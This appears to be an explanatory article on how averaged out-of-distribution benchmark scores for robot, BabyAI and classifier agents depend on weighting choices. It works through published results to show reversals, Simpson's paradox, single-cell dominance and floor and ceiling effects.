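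Unequal weights are appropriate when they reflect how the agent is known to be used. If the test episodes are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the agent, the episode-weighted mean estimates the success rate they will see. If the mix is known but the test counts don't match it, researchers can reweight the columns. Suppose a warehouse's records show that 10% of unfamiliar requests involve new objects, 60% new wording and 30% larger rooms, with the three levels equally common. Using the column averages from the nested mean, the expected score is 0.1 × 70 + 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 58%. This still relies on the optimistic guess for the empty cell. The expected score would have to be recalculated for a site with a different mix.

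Often nobody knows the mix of shift types. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, consider this problem for test questions arranged from easy to hard. Suppose that one model beats another by ρ on average across this range, but nobody knows where in the range the advantage lies. If the weights are unequal, the advantage could fall mostly where they are small, and the measured difference would be less than ρ. Sun and colleagues prove that only uniform weights guarantee a measured difference of at least ρ. They offer uniform weights as a default for people without prior information, and do not claim that they are always best.

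The same reasoning supports equal weights over a fixed list of shift types, but those weights are neutral only relative to that list, which the designer has to draw up. If the designer of the invented table split "new object" into "new colour" and "new shape", and the agent averaged 70% on each, objects would make up half of an equal-weight mean instead of a third. The nested mean would rise from 60.0% to 62.5% with no new information. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on a common scale, describes the same weakness in its own method, where arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty in effect doubles its weight.

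The choice of weights matters more when scores differ more between cells. In a comparison of two methods, moving a share q of the total weight from some cells to others changes the average gain by at most q times the difference between the largest and smallest gains. If one method gains 5 points over the other under every shift type, its average gain is 5 points under any weights. If its gains range from 1 to 21 points, moving a tenth of the weight can change the average by up to 2 points.

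### How published tables weight their results

In *DAIL*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents by offline reinforcement learning on a nine-room BabyAI level with four groups of instructions. They held out about 40% of the roughly 6,000 possible tasks for the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Their method, DAIL, estimates the whole distribution of returns for an action, whereas standard methods estimate only the mean. It also trains the agent to match recorded episodes with their instructions. GCBC, one of the baselines, imitates the recorded actions. The table shows OOD success rates averaged over three training runs.

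| Instruction group | GCBC (%) | DAIL (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 94.4 | 99.0 | 4.6 |
| Go to | 90.3 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| Pick up | 78.4 | 87.6 | 9.2 |
| Put next | 27.4 | 49.1 | 21.7 |
| "All", as published | 74.1 | 81.7 | 7.6 |
| Equal-weight mean of the four groups | 72.6 | 81.8 | 9.1 |

The "All" row is not the simple mean of the four rows above it, at least for GCBC. The table gives no episode counts, so readers can't work out each row's exact weight. The level's task generator is a likely reason the rows are weighted unequally. When Xie and colleagues drew a million tasks from it, most tasks came up fewer than 500 times, while some came up more than 4,000 times.

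Neither 7.6 nor 9.1 describes the gain on any group of instructions well. "Put next" alone accounts for 5.4 of the 9.1 points in the equal-weight gain. A user who only needs an agent to find things should expect a gain of about one point, which is within the variation between training runs. The overall gain can be anywhere from 1.0 to 21.7 points, depending on the weights. All of the gains here are positive, but when some are negative, changing the weights can also change which method scores higher.

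The breakdown also groups results by what the agent must do, but not by type of shift. The held-out tasks vary in colour, object type and location, and each of the table's four groups combines all three. The table can therefore show that DAIL helps most with "put next" instructions, but not whether it helps more with unfamiliar colours or locations.

A single column in a results table can also be an average. In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0.5, on a simulated task of placing an object on a plate. They compared PPO, a standard algorithm, with a version that also trains the model to ignore irrelevant visual changes and respond to relevant ones. Their results table has four out-of-distribution columns, for table texture, lighting, target pose and clutter. The clutter column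 is the mean of four tests, with 2, 4, 6 and 8 distracting objects, and the overall score averages the four columns equally. Each clutter test therefore has a weight of 1/16, compared with 1/4 for the lighting test.

| Model | Texture gain | Lighting gain | Pose gain | Clutter gain | Mean of four columns | Mean of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7.6 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 9.1 | 11.0 |
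| π0.5 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 12.9 | 13.8 | 16.6 | 15.4 |

Counting all seven tests equally raises the weight of clutter from 25% to 57%. The average gain goes up for OpenVLA, which gained most under clutter, and down for π0.5, which gained most under changed lighting. The method helps π0.5 by 7.5 points more than OpenVLA under the published weighting, but by only 4.4 points more when the seven tests count equally. The published weighting is still defensible, since it stops clutter from dominating just because it has four settings. Success also falls steeply within the clutter tests. With eight distractors, π0.5 succeeded in 33% of episodes with the new method and 21% with PPO, compared with clutter averages of 50% and 36%.

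Giving every cell the same number of trials removes accidental weighting. *RoboGene* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested physical two-armed robots on five tasks under five shifts: novel objects, new backgrounds, static distractors, changed lighting and changed instructions. Each method was given 60 trials for every combination of task and shift, or 300 per task and 1,500 in total. Because all 25 cells are the same size, the four averages are equal. The best policy scored 40.2%. That score still reflects a particular mixture of shifts, one the designers chose openly, in which lighting changes are exactly as common as instruction changes.

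Zhang and colleagues' main OOD table reports success by task and pools the five shifts within each task. The best policy scored 40% on hanging cups. It would have scored the same if it had succeeded in 40% of trials under every shift, or in 50% under four of them and never when the instruction changed. Someone worried about reworded instructions needs to know which happened. Separate scores for each shift would be easy to report because the design is balanced, with 60 trials for each combination of task and shift.

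Papers on the same benchmark can describe their averages differently. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) consists of 10,030 altered versions of simulated robot-arm tasks, covering seven shift types that include camera viewpoint, lighting and wording. Papers usually run one episode per version, so an average over all episodes weights each shift type by its number of versions. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) states that its overall score of 82.5% is weighted this way, and *RoboSeed* (2026) labels its score of 80.03% a micro-average. *LoopVLA* (2026) describes the overall figure as an average "across all dimensions", which could mean an average over all episodes or one that weights the seven shift types equally.

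*E0.5* (2026) reports an average success rate of 88.78% on this benchmark when weighting by episodes, and 88.97% when weighting the four groups of tasks equally. Each group contains between 2,402 and 2,591 versions, so the two averages were bound to be close. But the groups correspond to levels rather than shift types, so the small difference is weak evidence of what equal weights over the seven shift types would give. Success rates by shift type ranged from 84% for new starting positions of the robot to 99% for changed lighting.

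The choice of weights sometimes barely affects a ranking, even when group sizes are very unequal. *GENEB* (2026) compares 40 models of genomic data on 100 tasks in 13 categories, the largest with 30 tasks. Ranking the models by equal weight per task and by equal weight per category gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.988. Researchers who have the cell scores can make the same comparison in a few minutes to check whether a leaderboard depends on the weights.

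### Quantities for comparing methods

Researchers use the combined scores to compare methods in at least four ways. The absolute score is the OOD average itself. The gain is a method's OOD score minus a baseline's on the same tests. The relative drop compares a method with itself:

relative drop = (OOD score − ID score) / ID score,

so a fall from 80% to 68% is a relative drop of −15%. The extra OOD gain is the method's gain on OOD tests minus its gain on ID tests. Rearranging the terms shows that it also equals the baseline's generalisation gap minus the method's, with both gaps measured in percentage points.

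The same methods can rank differently depending on which of these quantities is used. In an invented example, the baseline scores 45% on ID tests and 30% on OOD tests.

| Method | ID | OOD | Gain | Relative drop | Extra OOD gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68% | 38 points | −15% | 3 points |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10 points | −20% | 5 points |

Method A has the higher score, the larger gain and the smaller relative drop, so someone choosing an agent to use would want A. Method B has the larger extra OOD gain because it loses 10 points between the two tests, while A loses 12. The extra OOD gain measures only how much more a method helps under shift than in familiar conditions. A method that raises an agent's score by the same number of points on both tests has an extra OOD gain of zero, however large its OOD gain.

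DAIL's published results show such a disagreement. Its overall score fell from 89.2% on ID tasks to 81.7% on OOD tasks, a relative drop of 8.4%, while GCBC's fell from 79.1% to 74.1%, a relative drop of 6.3%. DAIL's gain over GCBC was 10.1 points on ID tasks and 7.6 on OOD tasks, so its extra OOD gain is −2.5 points. DAIL is clearly the better agent on OOD tasks, but these figures are not evidence that it handles the shift especially well.

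The extra OOD gain also differs between instruction groups. It is 4.3 points for "open", −3.7 for "go to", −0.1 for "pick up" and −8.6 for "put next". The positive figure for "open" partly reflects a ceiling, since both methods scored about 97% on the ID version, leaving DAIL almost no room to improve there. On "put next", GCBC usually failed in both conditions, scoring about 27% in each, while DAIL fell from 57.9% to 49.1%.

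The two "All" rows appear to use different weights as well. For all six methods, the published ID figure is 2.6 to 4.5 points above the equal-weight mean of the four groups, while the OOD figure is at most 1.5 points above it. This suggests that the OOD test contained a larger share of difficult instructions. With equal weights in both conditions, DAIL's drop shrinks from 7.5 points to 4.9 and GCBC's from 5.0 to 2.9, so part of the published drop seems to come from a change in the mix of tasks. The difference between ID and OOD scores can measure the effect of a shift only if both scores use the same weights.

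Because the relative drop is a ratio, its average depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. The mean of DAIL's relative drops on the four groups is −6.6%, while the relative drop of its equal-weight mean is −5.6%. The order does not matter for the gain between two methods or the extra OOD gain, which are differences, as long as the weights are the same throughout. A paper that reports an average relative drop should state which order it used.

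In Zhang and colleagues' robot tests, the absolute score and the extra OOD gain lead to the same conclusion. They compared versions of the vision-language-action model π0 that were pretrained on different sets of tasks and then fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations of each test task. Without any shift, the version pretrained on RoboGene's automatically generated tasks averaged 48%, and the version pretrained on human-designed tasks averaged 38%. Under the five shifts, the RoboGene version fell by 16% to 40.2%, and the other fell by 50% to 19.0%. The RoboGene version's lead therefore grew from 10 points to 21.2, an extra OOD gain of 11.2 points. On weighing a beaker, both versions succeeded in 25% of trials without a shift, but under the shifts the RoboGene version succeeded in 21% and the other in 12%. The scores without a shift come from only 20 trials per task, so 25% represents five successes.

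## Ways an average can mislead

A method with an average gain of two points may help a little under every type of shift, or help a lot under one and hurt performance under another.

### Gains of opposite sign

Write g(i) for a method's gain over a baseline in cell i, and w(i) for that cell's weight. The average gain is

G = Σ w(i) × g(i).

Suppose a method gains 12 points with new objects and loses 10 with new wording. With equal weights, the average gain is G = 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 point. The method appears to have almost no effect, although its effect is large under both types of shift. Among the eight BabyAI levels that McCallum and colleagues tested, some gains are also positive and others negative.

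*JevVLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case. The researchers left several robot policies unchanged and trained a small module that chooses between the actions a policy proposes, or adjusts them slightly. On *LIBERO-Plus*, the module raised the success rate from 78.63% to 80.15%. It added a total of 173 successes across six of the seven shift types, including 57 with new camera viewpoints, but lost 21 with new background textures. A user who expects unfamiliar backgrounds might do better without the module, though that loss, 1.95 points over 1,076 tests, may be due to chance. *FAVR* (2026), which describes another method for adapting robot policies, reports its largest gains under changes in viewpoint, instruction and the robot's starting position, and a loss of 0.63 points under sensor noise.

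Gains and losses can still cancel out within a shift type when results are broken down by type. When Wang and colleagues regrouped the same tests by task family, the results ranged from a gain of 3.59 points to a loss of 0.64.

Gains and losses can cancel even between single episodes. On CLIPort, a set of 1,800 pick-and-place tests, Wang and colleagues counted "rescues", in which the module turned a failure into a success, and "harms", in which it did the opposite. A version of the module that lacked part of the visual input produced 70 of each, so its success rate was exactly the base policy's 34.22%. The full version produced 82 rescues and 59 harms. For comparison, a module with random, untrained weights produced 86 rescues and 96 harms, so interfering with a policy changes many outcomes even when the module has learned nothing.

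### One cell that decides the sign

Wang and colleagues also tested their module on VIMA, which has 13 task families with 100 test episodes each. The overall gain was 2.3 points, and one family, "twist", accounts for all of it.

| Task families | Base policy | With the module | Change in successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twist | 24 of 100 | 56 of 100 | +32 |
| The other twelve | 1,078 of 1,200 (89.8%) | 1,076 of 1,200 (89.7%) | −2 |
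| All thirteen | 1,102 of 1,300 (84.8%) | 1,132 of 1,300 (87.1%) | +30 |

With K equally weighted cells, a gain of g in one cell outweighs any average loss smaller than g/(K − 1) across the others. Here that threshold is 32/12, or about 2.7 points, so the module could have lowered success by 2.5 points in every other family and still raised the average.

A simple check is to recompute the average with each cell left out in turn. If the sign changes, as it does here without twist, the average mainly reflects one cell. That result can still be valuable, since the base policy failed three quarters of twist episodes. On MetaWorld, which has 50 tasks, the module's gain depended less on one task. A basketball task contributed 21 of the 32 extra successes, and without it the gain falls from 1.28 points to 0.45 but stays positive.

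Some other averages give single cells even more influence. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark that measures how much coding agents speed up software, uses a harmonic mean, in which very low scores count heavily. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in a score. Limiting how much any one task could lower a score reversed 8 of the 28 pairwise comparisons between eight submissions.

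An arithmetic mean limits each cell's influence to its weight, but a model can still top a leaderboard by improving on a minority of tasks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. On MMLU, which tests language models in 57 subjects, the median across models was 16 tasks.

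### Floors and ceilings

A cell where both methods score near 0% or near 100% can't show a difference between them. If such cells make up a share f of the total weight and the average gain in the remaining cells is g, the overall gain is about (1 − f) × g. A method that gains 20 points in four cells out of ten and nothing in the other six has an average gain of 8 points.

A score at the floor or ceiling can also change in only one direction. Wang and colleagues' base policy opened a faucet in every test, so the module could not improve on it, and success fell to 84%. On a CLIPort task of building a pyramid from blocks in unfamiliar colours, the policy scored 0% with and without the module. The twist family had room for a gain of 76 points, while the other twelve VIMA families had room for only about 10 on average. A cell with an unusually low baseline is therefore more likely than others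 to dominate the mean.

Strict scoring can create a floor effect, which hides differences between low-scoring programs. In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) compared programs that search for the cause of faults in large software systems. On one system, three programs scored 5.7%, 5.1% and 3.8% with partial credit. When Hu and colleagues counted only fully correct answers, all three tied at zero.

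Ceilings on ID tests distort the extra OOD gain, as in DAIL's results on "open" instructions. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a robustness benchmark for vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT scored 92.5% on unaltered tasks and 48.6% on altered ones, while π0.5 scored 97.0% and 62.7%. π0.5 led by 4.5 points on the unaltered tasks and about 14 on the altered ones, so its extra OOD gain is about 9.5 points. Even a perfect score on the unaltered tasks would have given it a lead of only 7.5 points there, so with the same lead on the altered tasks, its extra OOD gain could not have been below 6.5 points.

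Whether to keep floor and ceiling cells depends on what the average is meant to estimate. If the ten cells in the first example match the situations an agent will meet, 8 points is the correct estimate of the improvement its users will see. It is a poor estimate of the method's effect where improvement is possible. Researchers who want to estimate that effect should choose the cells using a separate set of baseline episodes. Otherwise they will tend to keep cells where the baseline scored low by chance, which exaggerates the new method's improvement.

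### When a change of weights reverses a ranking

Suppose two methods, A and B, face the same two shift types. Let d₁ be A's score minus B's under the first type and d₂ the same difference under the second. If the first type has weight w, A's overall lead is

D(w) = w × d₁ + (1 − w) × d₂.

If d₁ and d₂ have the same sign, D(w) has that sign for every w, so no choice of weights can reverse the ranking. If A wins the first type and B the second, d₁ is positive and d₂ is negative. Setting D(w) to zero gives the weight at which the methods tie:

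w* = |d₂| / (d₁ + |d₂|).

A leads when w is above w*, and B leads when it is below.

Three models from *LIBERO-MOR* show how much the tying weight can vary.

| Model | Altered vision | Altered language | Equal-weight mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56.23% | 66.71% | 61.47% |
| TBD-VLA | 60.85% | 53.17% | 57.01% |
| CogACT | 57.32% | 55.21% | 56.27% |

TBD-VLA beats π0.5 by 4.62 points on vision and loses by 13.54 on language. Their averages tie when vision's share of the total weight, w*, is 13.54/18.16, or about 0.75, and TBD-VLA leads only when the share is higher. Against CogACT, TBD-VLA wins by 3.53 points on vision and loses by 2.04 on language, so w* is 0.37. Its 0.7-point lead over CogACT under equal weights would disappear if about 13% of the total weight moved from vision to language. If a paper reports w* alongside the average, readers can judge whether their own mix of conditions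 would change the winner.

With more than two cells, if each method wins at least one cell, some choice of weights will reverse the ranking. Hu and colleagues compared 23 pairs of published programs in their field, each over three or four software systems, and found that the overall loser won on at least one system in 7 pairs. The win was distinguishable from chance in only two of those 7 pairs.

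Hu and colleagues then compared each overall lead with its spread, the standard deviation of the lead across systems. When the lead was larger than the spread, it held on every system in 14 of 15 cases. When it was smaller, it reversed on at least one system in 6 of 8 cases. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because differences that all have the same sign tend to have a large mean relative to their spread. Comparing the lead with the spread was also little help in predicting results on a new system. When they left one system out and ranked the programs on the rest, the ranking was wrong for the missing system in 4 of the 19 decisions where the lead exceeded the spread, and in 4 of the 17 where it did not.

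Other benchmarks differ in how much their rankings depend on the weights. *BenchScope* (2026) drew random weights for a set of six language-model benchmarks and found that the top model changed in 38% of draws, or 12% when the weights were close to equal. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, replaced experts' weights of 1, 3, 5 and 10 with equal ones and obtained nearly the same ranking (rank correlation 0.944).

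Model rankings are more consistent in some subjects than in others. In *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), models with higher overall accuracy in biology were also more accurate in every branch of biology. But in quantum mechanics, a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 56.5%, while a larger model from the same family scored 34.8%.

### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox is a relationship that holds in every subgroup but reverses when the subgroups are combined, though people sometimes use the name for any conflict between an average and its parts. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) formally defines the paradox and distinguishes it from weaker effects, such as an association that is stronger in the total than in any subgroup. When comparing two methods, the paradox would mean that method A scores higher than method B in every cell but has a lower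 average. TBD-VLA and π0.5 are not an example, because each scores higher in one of the cells.

The paradox can't occur when both methods face the same cells with the same weights. Let a(i) and b(i) be the scores of A and B in cell i. Suppose a(i) > b(i) in every cell, no weight is negative, and the weights sum to one. Then

Σ w(i) × a(i) − Σ w(i) × b(i) = Σ w(i) × [a(i) − b(i)] > 0.

Every term in the last sum is positive or zero, and at least one weight is positive, so at least one term is positive. A therefore has the higher average. The cells may differ in size, as long as each cell has the same weight for both methods.

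If A's average uses weights w(i) and B's uses different weights v(i), the difference between the averages has two parts:

Σ w(i) × [a(i) − b(i)] + Σ [w(i) − v(i)] × b(i).

The first part is A's real advantage. The second comes entirely from the mix of tests, and it can be large enough to reverse the result. This can happen when a reader takes scores from two papers that used the same shift types in different proportions, as in this invented example:

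| | New wording | Larger rooms | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in one paper | 90% of 100 episodes | 50% of 300 episodes | 60% |
| B, in another | 80% of 300 episodes | 40% of 100 episodes | 70% |

Agent A scores 10 points higher under each type of shift but 10 points lower overall. Its advantage within each type adds 10 points to the overall difference, but the mix of tests subtracts 20 because most of A's episodes were in larger rooms.

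Leaving out a cell has the same effect, since it gives that cell a weight of zero. If A scores 90%, 70% and 35% under three shift types, its mean is 65%. If B's paper reports only the first two, at 80% and 60%, B's mean is 70%. Over the two types they share, A's mean is 80% and B's is 70%.

Discarding failed runs can change a comparison in the same way. In Hu and colleagues' study, the program TraceRCA crashed on 17 of 90 cases. With the crashes counted as failures, it scored 53.3%, 1.1 points behind a rival, CIRCA. When those cases were excluded from TraceRCA's score but not from CIRCA's, TraceRCA rose to about 66% and led by 11.3 points. A robotics team would create the same problem by leaving out trials with hardware faults for only one method.

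A published example of a full reversal comes from image editing. Image harmonisation programs recolour and relight an object pasted into a photograph so that it looks as if it belongs there. Buljić and Muminović (2026), in *Only Means Only*, found that about a quarter of the test images in a standard benchmark used photographs that also appeared in training. For a program called DoveNet, the mean squared error was 70.90 lower on these shared images than on the rest, which made it look as if familiarity had helped a great deal. But when they sorted the images into eight bins by how much of the picture the pasted object covered, the error was higher on the shared images in every bin.

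The shared images had smaller pasted objects on average, which tends to lower the error over a whole picture because the program has fewer pixels to correct. Of the shared images, 99% also came from a single one of the benchmark's four source collections, compared with 44% of the others. The reversal is not good evidence that familiarity does harm, because the difference averaged over the bins was +16.36 with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 40.8, which includes zero, and because another program, Harmonizer, still had lower error on shared images in every bin.

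This comparison involves one program and two groups of images, so the proof above does not apply. A generalisation gap likewise compares one agent's results on two groups of episodes, so a different mix of route lengths in the ID and OOD tests could reverse its sign.

### When most of the shifts are mild

An OOD test set can also consist mostly of conditions that agents handle about as well as their training conditions. Let h be the weight of the hard shifts, and suppose an agent scores the same under mild shifts as it does on ID tests. Its OOD score is then

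(1 − h) × (ID score) + h × (score under hard shifts).

Suppose agent P scores 90% on ID tests and 30% under hard shifts, while agent Q scores 80% and 60%, and each agent matches its ID score under easier shifts. If hard shifts make up a fifth of the OOD tests, P's OOD score is 78% and Q's is 76%. P ranks higher because it does better under the easier shifts, although it succeeds half as often as Q under the hard ones. Q leads only when hard shifts have more than a quarter of the weight.

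Designers can't always tell in advance which shifts will be mild. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), just paraphrasing the instruction cut π0.5's success on two-armed tasks by 64% relative to its normal level. Success fell by 72% with no instruction, 88% with the instruction for another task and 91% with random English words.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive study of how mild cases can hide difficult ones. It examines classifiers, which label images or text. When researchers plot many classifiers' ID accuracy against their OOD accuracy, the points often lie close to a rising line, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Some take this to mean that classifiers seldom rely on spurious correlations, features that help on ID data and hurt elsewhere. A wildlife classifier that relies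 on them may do well on daylight photographs but fail on infrared ones. Salaudeen and colleagues tested whether the line persists within parts of the OOD data.

They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then looks for the subset s of a fixed size S that solves

minimise corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on s), subject to s containing S examples.

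The correlation is calculated across models, so a negative value means that models with better ID accuracy tend to do worse on the subset. OODSelect gives each example a number between 0 and 1, adjusts these numbers by gradient descent, and adds a penalty when their sum differs from S. It uses this method because checking every possible subset would take far too long.

The table gives results for the largest subsets for which Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last two columns give the correlations for random subsets of the same size and for the same number of the most often misclassified examples.

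| OOD data | Examples in full set | Examples in subset | Full set | OODSelect subset | Random subset | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Online comments about other groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
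| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 0.99 | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Photographs from a new collection | 2,656 | 800 | 0.95 | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| Wildlife at a new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 0.89 | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

In the X-ray data, higher ID accuracy was associated with lower OOD accuracy on about three quarters of the images, even though the correlation between the two over the full set was 0.85. In the sketch data, this negative relationship held for only 6% of the images.

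Because the method searches for subsets with a negative correlation, it could find some that reflect only quirks of the models used in the search. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this mainly by choosing subsets using 60% of the models, tuning the method on another 20%, and computing the final correlations on the remaining 20%. Subsets that reflected only such quirks should not have produced a negative correlation in the last group. In a further check, they used different families of architecture for choosing the subsets and for computing the final correlations. The correlations became weaker, but the conclusion held.

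The random subsets show that a smaller sample alone does not break the line. The most misclassified examples test whether OODSelect had only found hard or mislabelled cases. In small subsets of these, the correlation was usually zero, probably because of a floor effect, as almost every model failed on them. It never fell below −0.51, while OODSelect's subsets reached −0.99. This control is less informative for the largest subsets, because the hardest 55,000 X-rays make up most of the test set and so have a correlation close to that of the full set.

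The results are also stronger for some datasets than for others. Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a rank correlation, which outliers affect less, and report that their conclusions did not change. That is true of the X-rays and the online comments. But for the subsets in the table, the rank correlation was +0.28 for the slides from hospital 5 and +0.35 for the sketches, so a few unusual models may explain the two negative correlations in the table.

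The controls show that the pattern carries over to new models, but not that it would recur in new images. Most of the subsets also have no clear description. The selected X-rays included somewhat more patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs (68%, against 61% in the full set), but nobody could reliably use this difference to pick out such images in advance. Because OODSelect searches for the worst case, its subsets show how much an average can hide, but not how much it usually hides. Salaudeen and colleagues are suitably cautious in the abstract published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, where they write that the line "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples. Another version has "is often an artifact".

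All of this evidence comes from classifiers, which give one answer per example. An agent takes many actions, and an early mistake changes what it observes next. Researchers could run a simpler version of the test on agents, without searching for subsets, by correlating the agents' ID scores with their scores under each shift type. But they would need many agents. On the tissue slides, it took about 610 models before adding another changed the correlation by less than 1%.

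## Language feedback in BabyAI: the overall figure and the eight levels behind it

McCallum and colleagues' 2023 study of BabyAI agents is small enough to work through level by level, and in two of its comparisons a single level determines the sign of the average. They asked whether an agent trained on recorded episodes generalises better if it also receives automatic English comments on what it has just done. They report in the abstract that it does, whether the comments supplement the agent's other inputs or replace some of them. The results for individual levels support this for some combinations of inputs but not for others. They presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop on goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. Far more capable agents now exist, but papers still often report results the same way, with one overall figure and separate breakdowns by level and by shift type.

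### The agents and their feedback

The agents are variants of the Decision Transformer, a network that treats offline reinforcement learning as a prediction problem. It turns each recorded episode into a sequence

R̂₁, o₁, a₁, R̂₂, o₂, a₂, …

where o_t is the observation at step t, a_t is the action, and R̂_t is the return-to-go, the total reward from step t to the end of the episode. The network learns to predict each action from everything that comes before it. At test time, researchers start the sequence with a high return-to-go, so that the network predicts the actions that would be typical of a successful episode.

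McCallum and colleagues added language to this sequence. In each variant, the network receives the return-to-go, the instruction, feedback or some combination of these. Comparing two variants shows the effect of adding feedback to an existing input or replacing that input with feedback.

A program with access to the simulator's full state writes two kinds of feedback. Task Feedback tells the agent that it has completed a sub-goal, such as reaching the yellow ball it is supposed to put next to the green box. Rule Feedback tells the agent that an action had no effect because the environment does not allow it, such as walking through a closed door or putting one object on top of another. Rule Feedback does not depend on the instruction, so an agent can learn from it how the environment works but not what the instruction requires.

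The training episodes came from a policy that chose its actions at random. It rarely put a ball next to the right box, so most episodes of long tasks earned no reward. Even a successful episode is rewarded only at the last step, so its undiscounted return-to-go is the same throughout and doesn't show which actions mattered. Task Feedback marks the step at which the agent reached the ball, even if it never got to the box.

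This means that feedback could help because it arrives during the episode rather than because it is in English. McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) make this criticism of the earlier design in *FOSSIL*, a follow-up that uses a modified version of BabyAI. The earlier design compared frequent language feedback with a reward for success or failure only. In one *FOSSIL* experiment, an imitation-learning agent without feedback succeeded in 12.7% of episodes. Adding BabyAI's usual reward raised this to 13.7%, while adding small rewards for sub-goals and penalties for failed actions raised it to 69.5%. These agents learned from recordings of a planner, some with random mistakes mixed in, so the figures do not carry over directly to agents trained on random behaviour. They do show that numerical rewards and penalties alone can provide most of the benefit of step-by-step feedback.

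### Five held-out conditions on eight levels

McCallum and colleagues (2023) held out five kinds of condition across the eight levels, and each out-of-distribution test changes only one of them.

| Shift type | Condition that appears only in the OOD test | Required in the level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal object | The goal is a yellow box or a blue ball | A goal object |
| Fixed object | The goal must go next to a yellow box or a blue ball | A "put next to" instruction |
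| Starting position | The agent starts in the top left | A starting position that can vary |
| Relative goal location | The goal is "on your right" | Location words in the instruction |
| Room size | The room has a size that training left out | A room size that can vary |

The design has gaps because some tests work only with certain kinds of instruction, as the third column shows. Only a "put next to" instruction has a fixed object, the one that stays in place while the agent brings another to it. "On your right" can be held out only on levels whose instructions describe where an object is. A "go to" level without location words can therefore have at most three of the five tests.

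To get these conditions, McCallum and colleagues generated many BabyAI episodes and kept those with the right attributes, much as Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues later did. In *FOSSIL*, McCallum and colleagues say this approach scales poorly to large datasets or to more than one or two attributes. Their modified environment lets researchers set the attributes directly.

### Two averages that depend on one level

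The scores are goal-condition success rates, which give partial credit. In two of the comparisons, the overall OOD score changed only slightly, rising in one and falling in the other, but the score on one level in each changed by more than 23 points.

| Change to the agent's inputs | Published overall gain | Level with the largest change | Mean gain on the other seven levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Feedback added to the instruction | −2.15 | GoToLocal, −24.07 | about +0.85 |
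| Rule Feedback added to the return-to-go | +1.93 | GoToObj, +23.70 | about −0.80 |

Adding Task Feedback to the instruction improved scores on five of the eight levels, but a large drop on GoToLocal makes the average change slightly negative. Rule Feedback's average change is slightly positive, but only because of a large gain on GoToObj. Neither average is a good guide to a typical level, and either large change could partly reflect chance.

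Both levels are among the simplest in BabyAI. In GoToObj, the agent has to go to the only object in a single room. GoToLocal adds other objects to the room, so the agent has to choose the right one. An agent can solve GoToObj without understanding any words, by walking to whatever it finds. If the gain of 23.70 points on GoToObj is real, it probably reflects better movement, such as walking into walls less, so it would be weak evidence that the agent had become better at following instructions.

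The loss on GoToLocal is harder to explain. A "go to" task has one sub-goal, and completing it ends the episode. The agent gets no Task Feedback until it has already succeeded, so misreading the feedback can't have caused it to fail during the test. Either the additional input made training less effective or the two training runs differed by chance. The overall figure of −2.15 depends on this one unexplained result, so it is poor evidence that telling an agent about completed sub-goals hurts its performance.

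### Replacing the instruction, and the role of sub-goals

Replacing the instruction with feedback gave the clearest result, raising the overall OOD score by 4.96 points. The gain was close to zero on the two levels with one sub-goal and between 3.65 and 9.62 points on the other six. No single level accounts for the average, since the mean gain is still more than four points without the level that gained most.

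McCallum and colleagues infer that feedback is more useful when a task has several sub-goals. This fits how Task Feedback works. On a "put next to" task, the agent is told that it has picked up the ball when it still has to find the box, so the comment can affect what it does next. On a one-step task, the first such comment comes when the task is already finished.

This inference comes from comparing two levels with six others, and the levels differ in more than their number of sub-goals. Longer tasks also tend to involve more objects and more kinds of action. To isolate the effect, an experiment would keep the room and objects the same and lengthen only the instruction, from "go to the ball" to "pick up the ball" to "put the ball next to the box".

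Partial credit may also contribute to the pattern. Agents can earn it only on levels with several sub-goals, so the gains of 3.65 to 9.62 points on those levels could come from finishing more tasks or only from getting further before failing.

In *FOSSIL*, agents trained without feedback completed parts of many tasks but rarely finished a whole one, while agents trained with language feedback or rewards finished far more often. This is some evidence that feedback helps agents connect sub-goals, at least when the training recordings include full successes.

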